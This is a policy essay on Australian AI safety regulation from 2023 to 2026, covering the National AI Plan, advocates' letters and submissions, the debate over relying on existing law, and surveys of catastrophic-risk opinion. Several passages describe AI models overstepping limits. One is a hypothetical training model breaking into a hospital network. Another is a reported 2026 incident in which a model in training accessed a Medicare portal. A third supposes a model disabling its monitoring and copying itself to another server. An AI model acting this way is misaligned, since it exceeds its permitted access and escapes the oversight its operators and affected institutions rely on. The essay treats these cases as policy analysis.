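The *National AI Plan* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) has nine actions under three goals: capturing the opportunities of AI, spreading the benefits and keeping Australians safe. The last three actions are about safety.

In the safety chapter, the Australian Government promised to act decisively where necessary "as new technologies and frontier AI systems emerge". This wording is strange because frontier models had already been on sale for years by December 2025. The government also described artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, as a "future prospect" that national security agencies would address with their overseas partners.

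The chapter does not contain the words "misuse" or "loss of control". Its closest references to misuse are to AI-enabled crime, "bad actors" and a group of agencies working on synthetic biology and AI. It covers loss of control even less. The new AI Safety Institute would study "upstream" risks, which arise from a model's capabilities and from how developers build and train it. These could include a model escaping human direction, but the government did not mention that possibility.

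The department has a partial defence, because it noted at the front of the Plan that the Plan "remains distinct from" work on AI by security, defence, intelligence and law enforcement agencies. Those agencies may therefore have done some thinking about weapons and cyber attacks out of public view. But their secret work cannot put a public legal duty on a developer.

The government kept the option of regulating later. Regulators would report gaps in the law to the Institute, and the government said it "will not hesitate to intervene" if bad actors or broader harms required more rules. This arrangement depends on a regulator noticing the gap. The medicines regulator will notice if its rules don't fit a new diagnostic tool, but in December 2025 no Australian regulator was responsible for frontier models being trained overseas.

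### The case for existing law

Much harmful conduct, such as deceiving customers, is already illegal whether or not anyone uses AI to do it. The Treasury reviewed consumer law and found that buyers of AI products have the same protections as buyers of traditional goods, with only minor points to clarify. The Australian Government called the country's laws "largely technology-neutral". This is an advantage in a fast-moving field because a ban on misleading conduct still applies when a new model comes out, while a threshold for training compute might go out of date.

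Sector regulators also have knowledge that would be slow to rebuild. A medical device regulator employs people who can read a clinical trial, and a new AI regulator would have to hire similar staff or keep consulting the medical device regulator. In May 2026, Charlton said the government had not created a single AI regulator because the technology would be in "every single part of our economy", according to MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026). The Institute would identify emerging risks, and the government would allocate them to existing agencies.

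Parliament can add powers where the law falls short. In August 2024 it clarified that the offences for sharing sexual material without consent cover images created or altered with AI. The government has also committed to a digital duty of care, which would make technology companies responsible for preventing a range of online harms.

Charlton combined these points in July 2026. Agencies would pursue AI safety under existing laws, and the government would strengthen those laws where they proved too weak. In his view, this would produce rules faster, not reduce their number. Regulators can use their current powers immediately, whereas an AI act has to be drafted, passed by Parliament and given a body to enforce it. The government had been consulting since June 2023 without producing a bill, which lends some support to his point about speed, although the government was responsible for that delay.

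Several academics supported this approach in the Science Media Centre's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* (2025), a collection of about 30 expert comments on the Plan. Melissa McCradden, an ethicist and clinical researcher at the University of Adelaide, applauded the use of existing legislation, saying that strengthening current systems is often the quickest and most effective way to protect people. Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor at Macquarie University, thought relying on existing law would help avoid the gaps and overlaps that new technology laws tend to create. Emmanuelle Walkowiak of RMIT University liked that it left firms free to experiment before anyone fully understood AI's effects on work. ACS, the technology professionals' body, also welcomed the Plan in *Australia's New National AI Plan* (2025), but wanted more investment in skills.

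Javaan Chahl of the University of South Australia thought it almost impossible to define AI precisely enough for a court without accidentally covering ordinary software. This is a serious problem for a general AI law but a smaller one for a law about frontier models, because legislators could identify those models by training compute or expert designation.

Charlton described unsafe chatbots and unfair automated decisions as the familiar work of consumer protection and regulation, but said that the frontier "demands something harder". He also argued that unaligned AI should stay out of critical infrastructure, just as "we do not let aircraft fly without airworthiness certification". Australia had no equivalent certification for frontier models, and Charlton did not propose one in the speech.

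### The experts who doubted it

Rob Nicholls of the University of Sydney welcomed the idea of amending existing laws but didn't expect it to happen. The Science Media Centre quotes his example of competition rules that would apply before harm occurs. The Treasury had consulted on these rules in 2024 but still had not published the submissions. His criticism is hard to answer because the case for existing law depends on governments filling gaps promptly.

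Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, asked why the government had retreated from the regulation that Husic had supported. He expected AI to cause new harms that existing rules would miss, as social media had. Paul Salmon of the University of the Sunshine Coast called the decision disappointing and said that existing frameworks, principles and guidelines were not fit for purpose. In July 2026, Charlton announced that Salmon was joining the Institute to lead its safety science research.

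Armin Chitizadeh, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, compared AI to a house that nobody inspects until it starts sinking. He thought fixing AI after deployment could be extremely costly or impossible, which is an argument for acting earlier than most existing laws do. Hardly any of the other comments dealt with weapons or loss of control. Most were about jobs, skills, investment, data centres and the fairness of everyday AI systems, so they are weak evidence of how experts rated the Plan's treatment of frontier risk.

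### A model that helps someone build a weapon

In January 2024 the government had concluded that existing laws "do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur", a finding that the Senate committee repeated. The government did not explain in the Plan's safety chapter why it now had more confidence in those laws.

Suppose a man in Melbourne uses an American company's chatbot to work out how to produce and spread a toxin. The Crimes (Biological Weapons) Act 1976 prohibits him from developing or producing a biological weapon, and the Criminal Code makes it a crime to prepare for a terrorist act. Police can therefore arrest him under existing law before he hurts anyone. The National Health Security Act 2007 also regulates laboratories that handle the most dangerous biological agents, which makes some materials harder to get.

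These rules all apply to the man or the laboratory, and none is aimed at the company whose model helped him. Prosecutors would struggle to treat the company as an accomplice unless it had meant to help. His victims could try to sue it, but only after the attack. No general Australian law required the company to find out before release whether its model could help someone make a toxin, or to withhold the model if it could.

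One effective safeguard in a model can hinder many plotters at once, whereas police have to find each one separately. Australia relied on developers to build those safeguards voluntarily or because another country required them, and some did. But an Australian minister who doubted a company's tests would have had no dedicated power to demand better ones.

### A model that acts outside its instructions during training

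Suppose a company in California is training a model on a research task, and the model breaks into an Australian hospital's network to get data that nobody told it to take. The computer offences in the Criminal Code can apply to conduct overseas when the result occurs in Australia. But they are written for a person who causes the access and knows it is unauthorised. The model is not a legal person, and the engineers may not have known the intrusion was happening.

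The industry department had anticipated this difficulty. The Senate committee cites the department's September 2024 finding that many laws presume that humans take the actions and make the decisions, which leaves AI developers' responsibility unclear. The hospital might sue the company for negligence, but only after the break-in, and the defendant would be overseas.

Before the break-in, the clearest Australian duties fall on the hospital. Privacy law requires it to protect patients' records, and it may have further cyber security obligations if it counts as critical infrastructure. These duties are sensible, and good defences also help against human attackers. But the hospital cannot pause the training run or find out what the model did in earlier tests. The Australian government was in much the same position in June 2026, when an OpenAI model in training got into the Medicare statistics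 portal.

If the model instead switched off its monitoring and copied itself to another server in California, Australian law would probably impose no obligations on anyone, before or afterwards. This would be a more serious warning of loss of control than a stolen file. Defenders of existing law could fairly reply that American authorities are better placed to supervise an American training run, but Australia could still require companies that sell models to Australians to report such events, which it chose not to do in 2025.

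### The reply to the Senate committee

The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, 16 months after the final report. The response grouped the recommendations for an AI act, a definition of high-risk uses and the listing of general-purpose models with nine others in a single section, and neither accepted nor rejected these three. It restated that established laws would "remain the foundation" for managing AI risks, and named privacy, consumer, workplace, online safety and anti-discrimination law among them. It mentioned the Criminal Code only in connection with sexual images.

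The government went slightly further on frontier AI than in the Plan's safety chapter. It said the Institute would monitor and test frontier models, and that it was considering where further action would be needed as new frontier capabilities emerged. But the examples that followed were mostly about other subjects, including "nudify" apps, copyright, medical devices and generative AI in schools. The main exception was a paragraph on national security, which reported the Department of Home Affairs' view that AI would "almost certainly amplify and reshape" existing risks and might create unknown ones.

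In a section on jobs, the government suggested that the largest employment effects were at least a decade away, citing an analysis based on the capabilities of GPT-4, a model then three years old. This showed how far official evidence could lag behind the most advanced models, though it had no direct bearing on weapons or loss of control.

Hunter Jay, a software engineer who directs the Sydney AI Safety Space, had made a submission to the committee. In *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, he complained that the government had ignored the two most important categories of risk. The first was misuse of highly capable models. He argued that better models, especially open-weight ones, were rapidly increasing the number of people who could create an infectious disease or attack critical infrastructure. He said governments worldwide had failed by letting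 the public's security depend on voluntary and costly precautions by private companies.

His second category was loss of control, which he thought could become a danger within two to five years. He wanted the government to discuss how to align AI systems with moral values and what to do if nobody could, including pausing development. He welcomed the Institute but thought it was too small and had taken too long to arrive.

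Jay slightly overstated his case on misuse. The government had mentioned AI-enabled crime, the protection of critical infrastructure and the group on synthetic biology, although it did not explain how any of this would affect the developer of a dangerous model. He was right about loss of control, which the response does not discuss. The separation of the Plan from security work is a weak excuse here too, because the industry department had consulted Defence, Home Affairs and the Australian Signals Directorate in preparing the response. Jay noted that on the day the government tabled it, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was in Canberra to meet the government and was warning that "The bio risks are serious."

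## Submissions and open letters from safety researchers and advocates

Jay's complaint about the government's 2026 response was an old one. Since July 2023, a small network of Australian researchers, charities and start-ups had been urging ministers to take AI misuse and loss of control seriously. They organised open letters, gave evidence to Parliament and compared the parties' policies before the 2025 election. By December 2026 the government had adopted several of their ideas, though usually after other governments or events had also pushed it to do so.

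### Who the advocates are

The charity Good Ancestors coordinated most of this work. In Good Ancestors Policy's *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), a submission to a state inquiry, the charity said its purpose was to reduce existential risk (human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe) and improve humanity's long-term future.

The open letters carry the name Australians for AI Safety. The group's press release, *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes it as a civil-society initiative coordinated by the charity Good Ancestors. Greg Sadler is the charity's chief executive and the group's spokesperson. The letters, the election scorecard and several of the submissions therefore came largely from one team. The letters show how many people were willing to sign, but these documents are not independent expressions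 of concern.

Other contributors included the Gradient Institute, which made the 2023 submission that distinguished application risk from development risk, and Harmony Intelligence, a start-up that tests frontier models for AI companies and governments. Its tests look for risks such as cyber attacks, bioterrorism and loss of control. The individual academics included Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher at Oxford who wrote *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, and Paul Salmon, who later joined the government's AI Safety Institute.

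### The July 2023 letter to Husic

The first letter went to Husic while his department's consultation was open. According to Australians for AI Safety's *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, he had dismissed the possibility of catastrophic or existential harm as "darkly negative". The signatories asked him to recognise such risks and address them alongside better-understood ones. They also asked him to work with other countries on AI governance and support safety research in Australian universities.

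Sadler said the signatories weren't being alarmist and only wanted AI safety to be "part of the mix". He cited UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had said in June that the world must take experts' warnings about AI seriously. This appeal to authority gave Husic no new evidence. Richard Dazeley, an AI professor at Deakin University, made a more practical argument, which a minister could have accepted even while finding extinction far-fetched. Dazeley thought it neither safe nor ethical to release increasingly advanced systems before researchers had the tools to analyse and monitor them, and he wanted regulation to require transparency from AI labs.

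Good Ancestors also ran workshops to help the public write submissions to the consultation. About 50 people had attended by the day the letter came out, and most said they would probably not have made a submission otherwise. One person prepared a response with the AI Safety Melbourne community and published it as *Submission to government* (2023). It argued that the department underestimated existential risk and had failed to define "safe and responsible AI". Some of the concern about frontier models that the department later reported from the consultation probably reflected this organising, although the people who had help with their submissions may have been just as sincere.

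The government moved towards the letter's position over the next six months. In November 2023, Husic announced that Australia had joined the European Union and 27 countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*). The interim response of January 2024 gave the letter's signatories much of the recognition they had wanted, but not the domestic measures.

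### The August 2024 call for an institute

A year later, the advocates focused on calling for a national AI safety institute. Sadler and Soroush Pour, Harmony Intelligence's chief executive, testified in favour of one to the Senate committee, and more than 40 Australian AI experts requested one in a joint submission. According to Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, the experts argued that people often learn lessons only after something goes wrong, and that this would be too dangerous with systems that approach or surpass human abilities.

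Pour warned that the next generation of models could pose grave risks to public safety. He also said an institute could help create a powerful new export industry. He had a commercial interest in that forecast because his company, Harmony Intelligence, belonged to the industry. Parliament of Australia's *Submissions and additional information* lists written submissions to the committee from Harmony Intelligence, OpenAI, the Department of Defence and the Department of Home Affairs.

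Microsoft also supported the idea. Lee Hickin, its AI technology and policy lead for Asia, told the senators that Australia would benefit from joining the network of institutes that Britain, the United States, Japan and others were setting up. A company has little to lose by supporting such an institute, because it tests models and gives advice but does not impose legal duties. David Pocock, an independent senator, said "That seems very doable to me" after hearing what Britain and Canada were spending on theirs.

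The advocates also argued that Australia had already promised an institute when it joined the Seoul Declaration in May 2024. Husic had not said how he would meet that commitment. In the committee's final report, Pocock recommended creating an institute, but neither major party took a position. The government had already announced one by the time it formally responded to the committee.

### The 2025 election letter and scorecard

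On 24 March 2025, Australians for AI Safety published an open letter demanding that the next government create an AI safety institute and pass an AI act with mandatory guardrails. In Australians for AI Safety's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025), Sadler called it a dangerous precedent for Australia to make specific commitments and not follow through. He said Australia was the only Seoul signatory without an AI safety institute.

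The organisers deliberately chose relatively narrow requests that Australian politics could realistically deliver, according to *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*. Forecasts at the time gave about a 40% chance of a hung parliament, in which minor parties and independents could have bargained for an AI policy in return for their support. Some Australian activists and academics wanted much more, and in October 2025 they were among more than 800 people who signed an international letter calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) until there was broad consensus that developers could build it safely, according to InnovationAus' *Australians Join Global Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

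In the letter, the campaigners compared AI to aviation, arguing that strict safety rules had allowed the airline industry to flourish by making passengers confident enough to fly. Ord was more concerned about influence, saying that without an institute Australia might have "little say on the AI systems that will increasingly affect its future". Sadler developed the point in Open Forum's *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?*, warning that other countries could use Australia's dependence on their AI as a bargaining chip. An institute would give Australia expertise and a place in technical meetings, but would not reduce its dependence on imported models.

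More than 200 people, including experts, public figures and concerned citizens, had signed the letter by 7 April. Two days later, the campaign held an online town hall, announced in Australians for AI Safety's *The $600 Billion Question* (2025). The organisers said they also wanted to hear from people who disagreed with the letter. The panel included Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, and Liam Carroll, a safety researcher at the Gradient Institute.

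The final scorecard came out on 30 April, days before the election. The Greens, the Animal Justice Party, the Indigenous-Aboriginal Party of Australia and Trumpet of Patriots, a populist right-wing party, fully supported both demands, as did Pocock and several other independents. The Libertarian Party generally opposed the demands as "government schemes". Labor received a question mark. The Coalition accused Labor of having "completely failed to take decisive action" but did not say whether it supported an institute or an act.

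The scorecard found no clear campaign position from Labor, but Startup Daily's *The Australian government is launching an AI safety institute* (2025) later described the Institute as fulfilling a promise Labor had made before the election. That promise may have been the Seoul commitment, which the Labor government had made a year earlier. In any case, Labor won a large majority and did not need the votes of the parties that had endorsed the letter.

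### The letter and white paper for the new ministers

Ayres received the letter, which by then had hundreds of signatures, on 14 May 2025, his first day as industry minister. Charlton was sent a copy. The campaigners told them in Australians for AI Safety's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025) that Husic had been slow on both the institute and the act.

In a white paper covering 2025 to 2028, Good Ancestors made the two main demands and also recommended that Australia host the next international AI summit and revise the voluntary safety standard. It warned of mass unemployment, threats to critical infrastructure, interference in democracy and the use of AI to develop biological weapons. Sadler said leading developers were already warning that their systems were nearly able to help create novel threats.

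Most of the campaigners' case to the ministers, however, was economic. They argued that Australians would not use AI they did not trust, so safety measures would help deliver the Treasurer's productivity agenda. Good Ancestors now described itself as a charity "dedicated to improving long-term outcomes", a softer phrase than its 2023 reference to existential risk. This was a sensible way to lobby a government preoccupied with productivity, but ministers could accept the argument about trust and respond with better consumer protection, without acting on weapons or loss of control.

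The ministers first responded on 25 November by announcing the Institute. In the announcement, Ayres said that Australians needed protection from "any malign uses of AI" (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). A week later, the government released the National AI Plan, which left out the AI act.

Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) called the announcement a "great start" but warned that the institute's success would depend on who led it and how well it kept to its mission.

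### What Good Ancestors asked for in its submissions

Good Ancestors' submissions went into more practical detail than the letters did. According to the charity's own summary of its earliest submission on AI regulation, made to the 2023 consultation, it wanted the government to acknowledge catastrophic and existential risks and to widen its risk management to cover three groups of harm: those already happening, such as misinformation and algorithmic bias; existing harms that AI would intensify, such as personalised scams; and new ones, such as the misuse of dangerous emergent capabilities or "rogue AIs". It worried that officials might be disregarding the worst outcomes in pursuit of economic benefit.

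It also asked for an Australian lab to assess AI models and build safe ones, more AI expertise in government, and a legal system that held people accountable for the harm their AI systems caused. Building models would have cost far more than testing them, and the charity's later campaigns asked only for testing, research and advice.

Good Ancestors' 2024 submission to the Senate committee, *Commonwealth Senate inquiry on adopting AI*, describes an AI safety institute that would evaluate advanced systems, drive research on frontier safety, and work with institutes overseas. The submission explains misuse and loss of control separately, which helps its case because a measure against one may do nothing about the other.

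In the same submission, Good Ancestors also proposed requiring safety screening of synthetic DNA, a measure that did not involve AI companies. Laboratories can order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, and someone trying to make a dangerous virus might do the same. The proposal would change the rules in BICON, the government's system of import conditions for biological goods, to require the screening. A supplier would check an order for sequences from dangerous organisms before sending it.

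This idea is strong because it does not depend on a developer's cooperation. It would be just as useful against someone running an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, which the government's proposed guardrails could do little to prevent. But an import rule would not cover DNA made in Australia, and screening would not help against a cyber attack.

The Treasury began reviewing how consumer law applied to AI in October 2024. The charity Good Ancestors argued in its *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* that AI's capabilities had advanced faster than the work of making it safe, and that this created foundational problems for consumer law. For example, a guarantee of acceptable quality is hard to apply to a frontier model because its developer, unlike a kettle's manufacturer, may not know everything the product can do. The Treasury was not persuaded that the problem was so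 fundamental.

Good Ancestors' *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26*, from January 2025, was the most openly economic submission. The charity said AI adoption could be worth between A$45 billion and A$600 billion a year to Australia by 2030. The top figure, which the campaign used to advertise its town hall, is more than 13 times the bottom one. The charity also argued that an institute would speed up adoption by addressing public concern and would help Australian firms win a share of the market for AI testing and assurance. Neither estimate of AI's value shows how much of the benefit would depend on having an institute.

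The charity made a separate submission on the government's cyber security strategy.

### Evidence to the joint committee in 2026

When the joint committee began its hearings in October 2026, some of the starkest warnings came from the AI industry. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, wrote that capabilities were advancing faster than the technical work needed to keep models under control, and that the industry needed to slow down. The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026) reports that the company called on governments, including Australia's, to impose safety obligations on AI companies. In 2023, Australian advocates had struggled to get a minister to discuss such obligations.

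In the same submission, Anthropic also asked Australia to adopt frontier models faster for defence and national security, let companies train them in the country, and grant targeted copyright exemptions. Its warning may well be right, but Anthropic sells frontier models and would gain from all three. OpenAI had its own reasons to be accommodating after the Medicare portal incident. According to Xinhua, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

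Toby Walsh wrote in *The Guardian* that it was disappointing the committee members "didn't lob a few harder questions" at Kwon. Brookes (2026) reports in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* that when Walsh appeared on 21 October, the deputy chair, Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why he had not supplied the questions himself. The exchange was petty, but it showed how heavily a parliamentary committee can depend on outside experts when questioning a frontier developer.

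A petition on the website of the campaigning organisation GetUp complained that Labor and the Coalition dominated the inquiry. Its author compared AI with social media, where governments had failed to set limits early. Labor and the Coalition had declined to take a clear position on the advocates' scorecard 16 months earlier.

### Whether catastrophic risk distracts from present harms

Critics of this kind of advocacy regard talk of extinction as hype that draws attention away from people whom automated systems are already hurting. One Australian example is Robodebt, a government scheme that used automated calculations to pursue hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients for debts, many of which they did not owe. A royal commission reported on the scheme in July 2023, the month of the first letter. The software was crude and used no frontier model. A minister who had just read that report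 could reasonably have thought that faulty decisions by ordinary software deserved attention before rogue AI did.

Digital Rights Watch, which campaigns for people's rights online, puts present harms ahead of future risks in its *Submission to Inquiry into artificial intelligence and data centres* (2026). It objects to the largest AI companies' demand for data and to how the industry distributes its burdens and benefits. It says Australia is underprepared for the problems these companies are already causing, "let alone those that are to come".

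Critics also suspect the motives behind such warnings. Warning that a product might end civilisation advertises the product's power, and can make a dispute about copyright or working conditions seem trivial. Anthropic gave these critics some support by putting its warning in the same submission as its request for copyright exemptions. But a self-interested warning can still be true, and Good Ancestors and the academics were not selling models.

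The advocates' main reply was that governments don't have to choose. Good Ancestors' 2023 submission had covered bias and misinformation as well as rogue AI, and Sadler's "part of the mix" made the same point. Jenna Ong, a community organiser in Canberra, said she did not know for sure whether AI was an existential risk but wanted common-sense precautions in case it was. The Law Council of Australia, which was not part of this campaign, also told the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence that AI brought both foreseeable risks and risks that were not yet known.

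This reply works well for measures that help with both kinds of harm. Access to a model's test results, for example, could help an official investigate discrimination as well as cyber attacks. The reply works less well for budgets and staff. A specialist who spends the year testing whether a model can help make a pathogen is not examining welfare software, and somebody has to decide how many people to hire for each job. The critics are right to insist on that choice. Still, the break-ins of 2026 made it much harder to dismiss models acting outside their instructions as a distraction from real events. By July, before the government learned of the Medicare incident, Charlton was already saying that AI systems were "cheating, deceiving, going their own way".

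### The fear of lost investment

Industry groups rarely opposed all regulation. In 2023 the AIIA, the technology industry association that later welcomed the guardrail proposals, said it accepted the challenges of generative AI and wanted government frameworks, but without "roadblocks for industry growth", Startup Daily reported. Its *Submission to the Select Committee on adopting Artificial Intelligence* (2024) supported AI regulation that could adapt as the technology advanced, and listed encouraging innovation and productivity as the first aim of such regulation. In their dissent, McGrath and Reynolds similarly called AI governance one of the century's greatest policy challenges but insisted that safeguards should not infringe on AI's economic opportunities.

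Microsoft and Google were blunter by 2026, telling the joint committee that over-regulation could make Australia an unattractive place to invest and cause it to miss a productivity boom. Google said existing laws covered AI and that each sector should manage its own rules. It argued that local firms could face higher export costs and wait longer for new technology if Australia regulated AI differently from other countries. Andrew McKellar, chief executive of the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, accepted that the government should set standards but wanted them to be internationally aligned.

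Google's warning deserves weight because Australia is a small market, and a company could decide that a test unique to Australia was not worth the trouble. That risk is smaller if Australia's rules match foreign ones. The department had intended its guardrails to do this, and the advocates repeatedly cited foreign institutes and the European Union's AI Act as models.

They also made an economic case for regulation. Jisoo Kim, founder of CLEAR AI, said Australian businesses wanted clear regulation for the same reason that car buyers want somebody else to have checked the brakes. Terry Flew of the University of Sydney said people would be reluctant to use AI they did not trust, and the campaigners quoted surveys showing low trust. This is a plausible argument for regulating the AI that a bank or clinic uses, but a weaker one for addressing catastrophic risk. A customer who distrusts a chatbot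 may be worried about wrong answers or privacy, and would gain little confidence from a test for weapons knowledge.

### Which demands the government met

In 2025, the same signatories asked the same ministers for an institute and an act, and within eight days the ministers announced the institute and released a plan that did not include the act. This timing does not show that the letters changed policy. The government's Seoul commitment and the example of other countries help explain why it agreed to the institute but not the act. An institute was also easier to establish because it required a budget but no legislation or conflict with industry.

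The proposal for a regulator had a more immediate cause. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* linked it to the Medicare incident. The joint committee's final report also covered a new safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, but it came out after the government's announcement. The advocates had at least prepared officials for the idea by repeatedly giving them detailed proposals over three years.

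| Demand | Who asked, and when | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety institute | Good Ancestors in 2023, as a national AI lab; experts' joint submission in 2024; open letters in March and May 2025 | Partly met. Ministers announced the Institute on 25 November 2025, and it was testing models by July 2026. It belongs to the industry department, whereas the campaigners wanted an independent body. |
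| AI act with mandatory guardrails | Open letters in March and May 2025 | Not met. The government chose existing law in December 2025. The six duties it announced on 10 November 2026 cover frontier companies only and are not yet law. |
| Regulator | Implied in the 2025 demand for an act, which would need somebody to enforce it | Announced on 10 November 2026, but Parliament has not yet passed the duties it would enforce. |
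| Funding for safety research | Open letter and Good Ancestors' submission in 2023 | Partly met. Charlton announced in July 2026 that Salmon would lead research at the Institute. The 2023 letter had asked for more support for universities. |
| Recognition of catastrophic risk | Open letter and Good Ancestors' submission in 2023 | Met, but unevenly. The government signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 and acknowledged risks to humanity in January 2024. It did not mention loss of control in the safety chapter of its December 2025 plan, and Charlton returned to the subject in July 2026. |

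## Surveys and expert estimates of catastrophic risk

The advocates often told ministers that the public and the experts agreed with them. Their main Australian evidence was two University of Queensland surveys, from 2024 and 2025, and an expert survey that Good Ancestors released in August 2025. The public surveys are good evidence that most Australians want stricter rules for AI. The estimates of how likely a catastrophe is and how many people it would kill are much weaker.

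### What the public said in 2024

*80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* (Noetel, Saeri and Graham, 2024) reported on an online survey of 1,141 adults in January and February 2024. The survey found that 80% thought preventing catastrophic risks from advanced AI should be a global priority on par with pandemics and nuclear war.

The survey statement closely followed one that prominent AI scientists signed in May 2023, quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025): "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Respondents were therefore judging extinction, although the researchers' article called it catastrophic risk. They could agree that the world should try to prevent extinction without believing it was likely, and only about a third thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years.

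Respondents also picked their top three AI priorities for the government, and the most popular was preventing "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes from AI". All the options were within AI policy, so respondents did not have to weigh AI safety against hospitals or housing. The most popular option was also broad enough to cover both a fatal software fault and an engineered pandemic.

Support for specific measures was also high. Of those surveyed, 86% wanted a new government body for AI, similar to the medicines regulator, and two-thirds would have supported a six-month pause in AI development. Noetel and his co-authors contrasted these results with the government's interim response, published weeks earlier, which they thought relied too much on voluntary measures. Still, more people supported developing AI (about four in ten) than opposed it (three in ten).

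### The 2025 survey

The second survey had 933 respondents. The university compiled the survey's technical report on 26 November 2025 (University of Queensland, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026), so people answered before the government released the National AI Plan. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026), Noetel used the results to argue against the Productivity Commission's view that AI-specific rules should be a last resort.

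When respondents had to choose, 74% worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much. Most (72%) said the government should put managing risks ahead of driving innovation. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure AI safety.

This time the researchers also asked about trade-offs. They found that 80% of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a delay of 50 years. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

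### How far to trust the polls

Forced-choice questions are a weakness because people who want a bit of both have to pick a side. Minderoo Foundation (2026), a philanthropic organisation, commissioned a separate online survey of 2,010 people. Respondents preferred a "balanced" approach when it was offered, but 69% chose strict rules when it was not. The university's 72% and 74% therefore seem about right as measures of which way people lean, but they overstate how many hold a firm view.

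The trade-off questions have a different problem. They tell respondents how large the risk is, so someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a million has to answer as though it were 5%. One of the researchers behind the 2024 survey has acknowledged that most people, including researchers, are bad at judging probabilities between 0.001% and 10%. When a reader suggested that the 2024 questions had drawn out more concern than people felt, the same researcher did not know whether clearer trade-offs would have changed the answers. The 2025 results suggest that the answers would not have changed much, at least among people willing to accept the premise.

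The 2024 respondents came from a commercial online panel. The researchers set quotas for gender, age and state, then adjusted the results to match the census. This corrects for having too few young men, for example, but not for any difference in outlook between people who join survey panels and people who don't. One commercial panel in the Social Research Centre's *Australian Comparative Study of Survey Methods* (2024) valued a completed survey at about $1. People offered so little may not think carefully about whether to accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for a longer life.

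Still, other pollsters using different methods also found widespread concern. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports an October 2025 text-message poll of 3,543 adults, in which 25% said AI presented a risk of human extinction within 20 years, up from 20% in 2023. Independent checks are also useful because the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which paid for the 2024 survey, belongs to a movement that has long treated AI catastrophe as a priority.

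Noetel wrote that nobody would fly if five large airliners crashed every day, and that AI was about that dangerous. Yet *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) found that half of Australians use AI regularly, despite low trust in it. This is weaker evidence against Noetel than it first appears, because staying off a plane protects a passenger from a crash, while giving up chatbots doesn't make anyone safer from an engineered pandemic. People can reasonably use a product and still want the government to make its manufacturer more careful.

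Large majorities of Australians support strict AI rules when an interviewer raises the subject, but the advocates' case is weaker when judged by public attention, which is a better test. Only 9% of Australians had heard of the AI Safety Institute or the National AI Plan, according to Minderoo Foundation. A minister could fairly doubt that many supporters of strict rules will change their vote over the issue.

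### Rebuilding the 4,000-fold safety gap

The "4,000 times" in Noetel's headline compares the deaths implied by forecasters' estimates with the deaths in commercial aviation. It does not measure how badly people underestimate anything. His article gives the starting figures and the results but not the calculation. Four steps reproduce both his lower figure of 4,000 and his upper figure of 30,000.

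1. Set the acceptable risk. In the 2025 survey, 94% of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel puts the risk of dying at 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year worldwide.

2. Take a forecast. Noetel cites a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. These figures match the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which published its results in 2023. Its superforecasters (generalists with good records on earlier questions) gave about 2%, and its AI experts gave 12%. A catastrophe meant at least 800 million deaths, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, note. The two groups put the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.38% and 3%.

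3. Convert the forecast into deaths per year. For the superforecasters, 2% of 800 million is 16 million deaths, and 0.38% of the world's 8 billion people is another 30.4 million. Spreading the total of 46.4 million over the 75 years to 2100 gives about 619,000 deaths a year. The same sum for the AI experts gives about 4.5 million.

4. Divide by 150. The answers are about 4,100 and 30,000.

Noetel compared the risk to five crashes a day of a Boeing 787 Dreamliner with about 330 people on board, which would also kill roughly 600,000 people a year. This figure is a worldwide average over 75 years, and nearly all of it comes from events that have never happened, although Noetel described it as the risk Australians "currently face". Australia's share by population would be about 2,000 deaths a year.

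The method counts extinction twice, since an extinction is also a catastrophe. Correcting this only lowers the answer from 4,100 to about 3,900, and other choices affect it far more.

| Change to the lower estimate | Resulting gap |
|---|---|
| No change | 4,100 times |
| Use the AI experts' forecasts of 12% and 3% | 30,000 times |
| Leave out extinction and count only the 2% chance of 800 million deaths | 1,400 times |
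| Assume both forecasts are ten times too high | 410 times |
| Spread the deaths over 25 years instead of 75 | 12,400 times |
| Allow 1 death in 30 million for each day a person uses AI, with a billion daily users | 50 times |
| Accept an annual risk of death of 1 in a million per person | 77 times |
| Accept an annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000 per person | 0.8 times |

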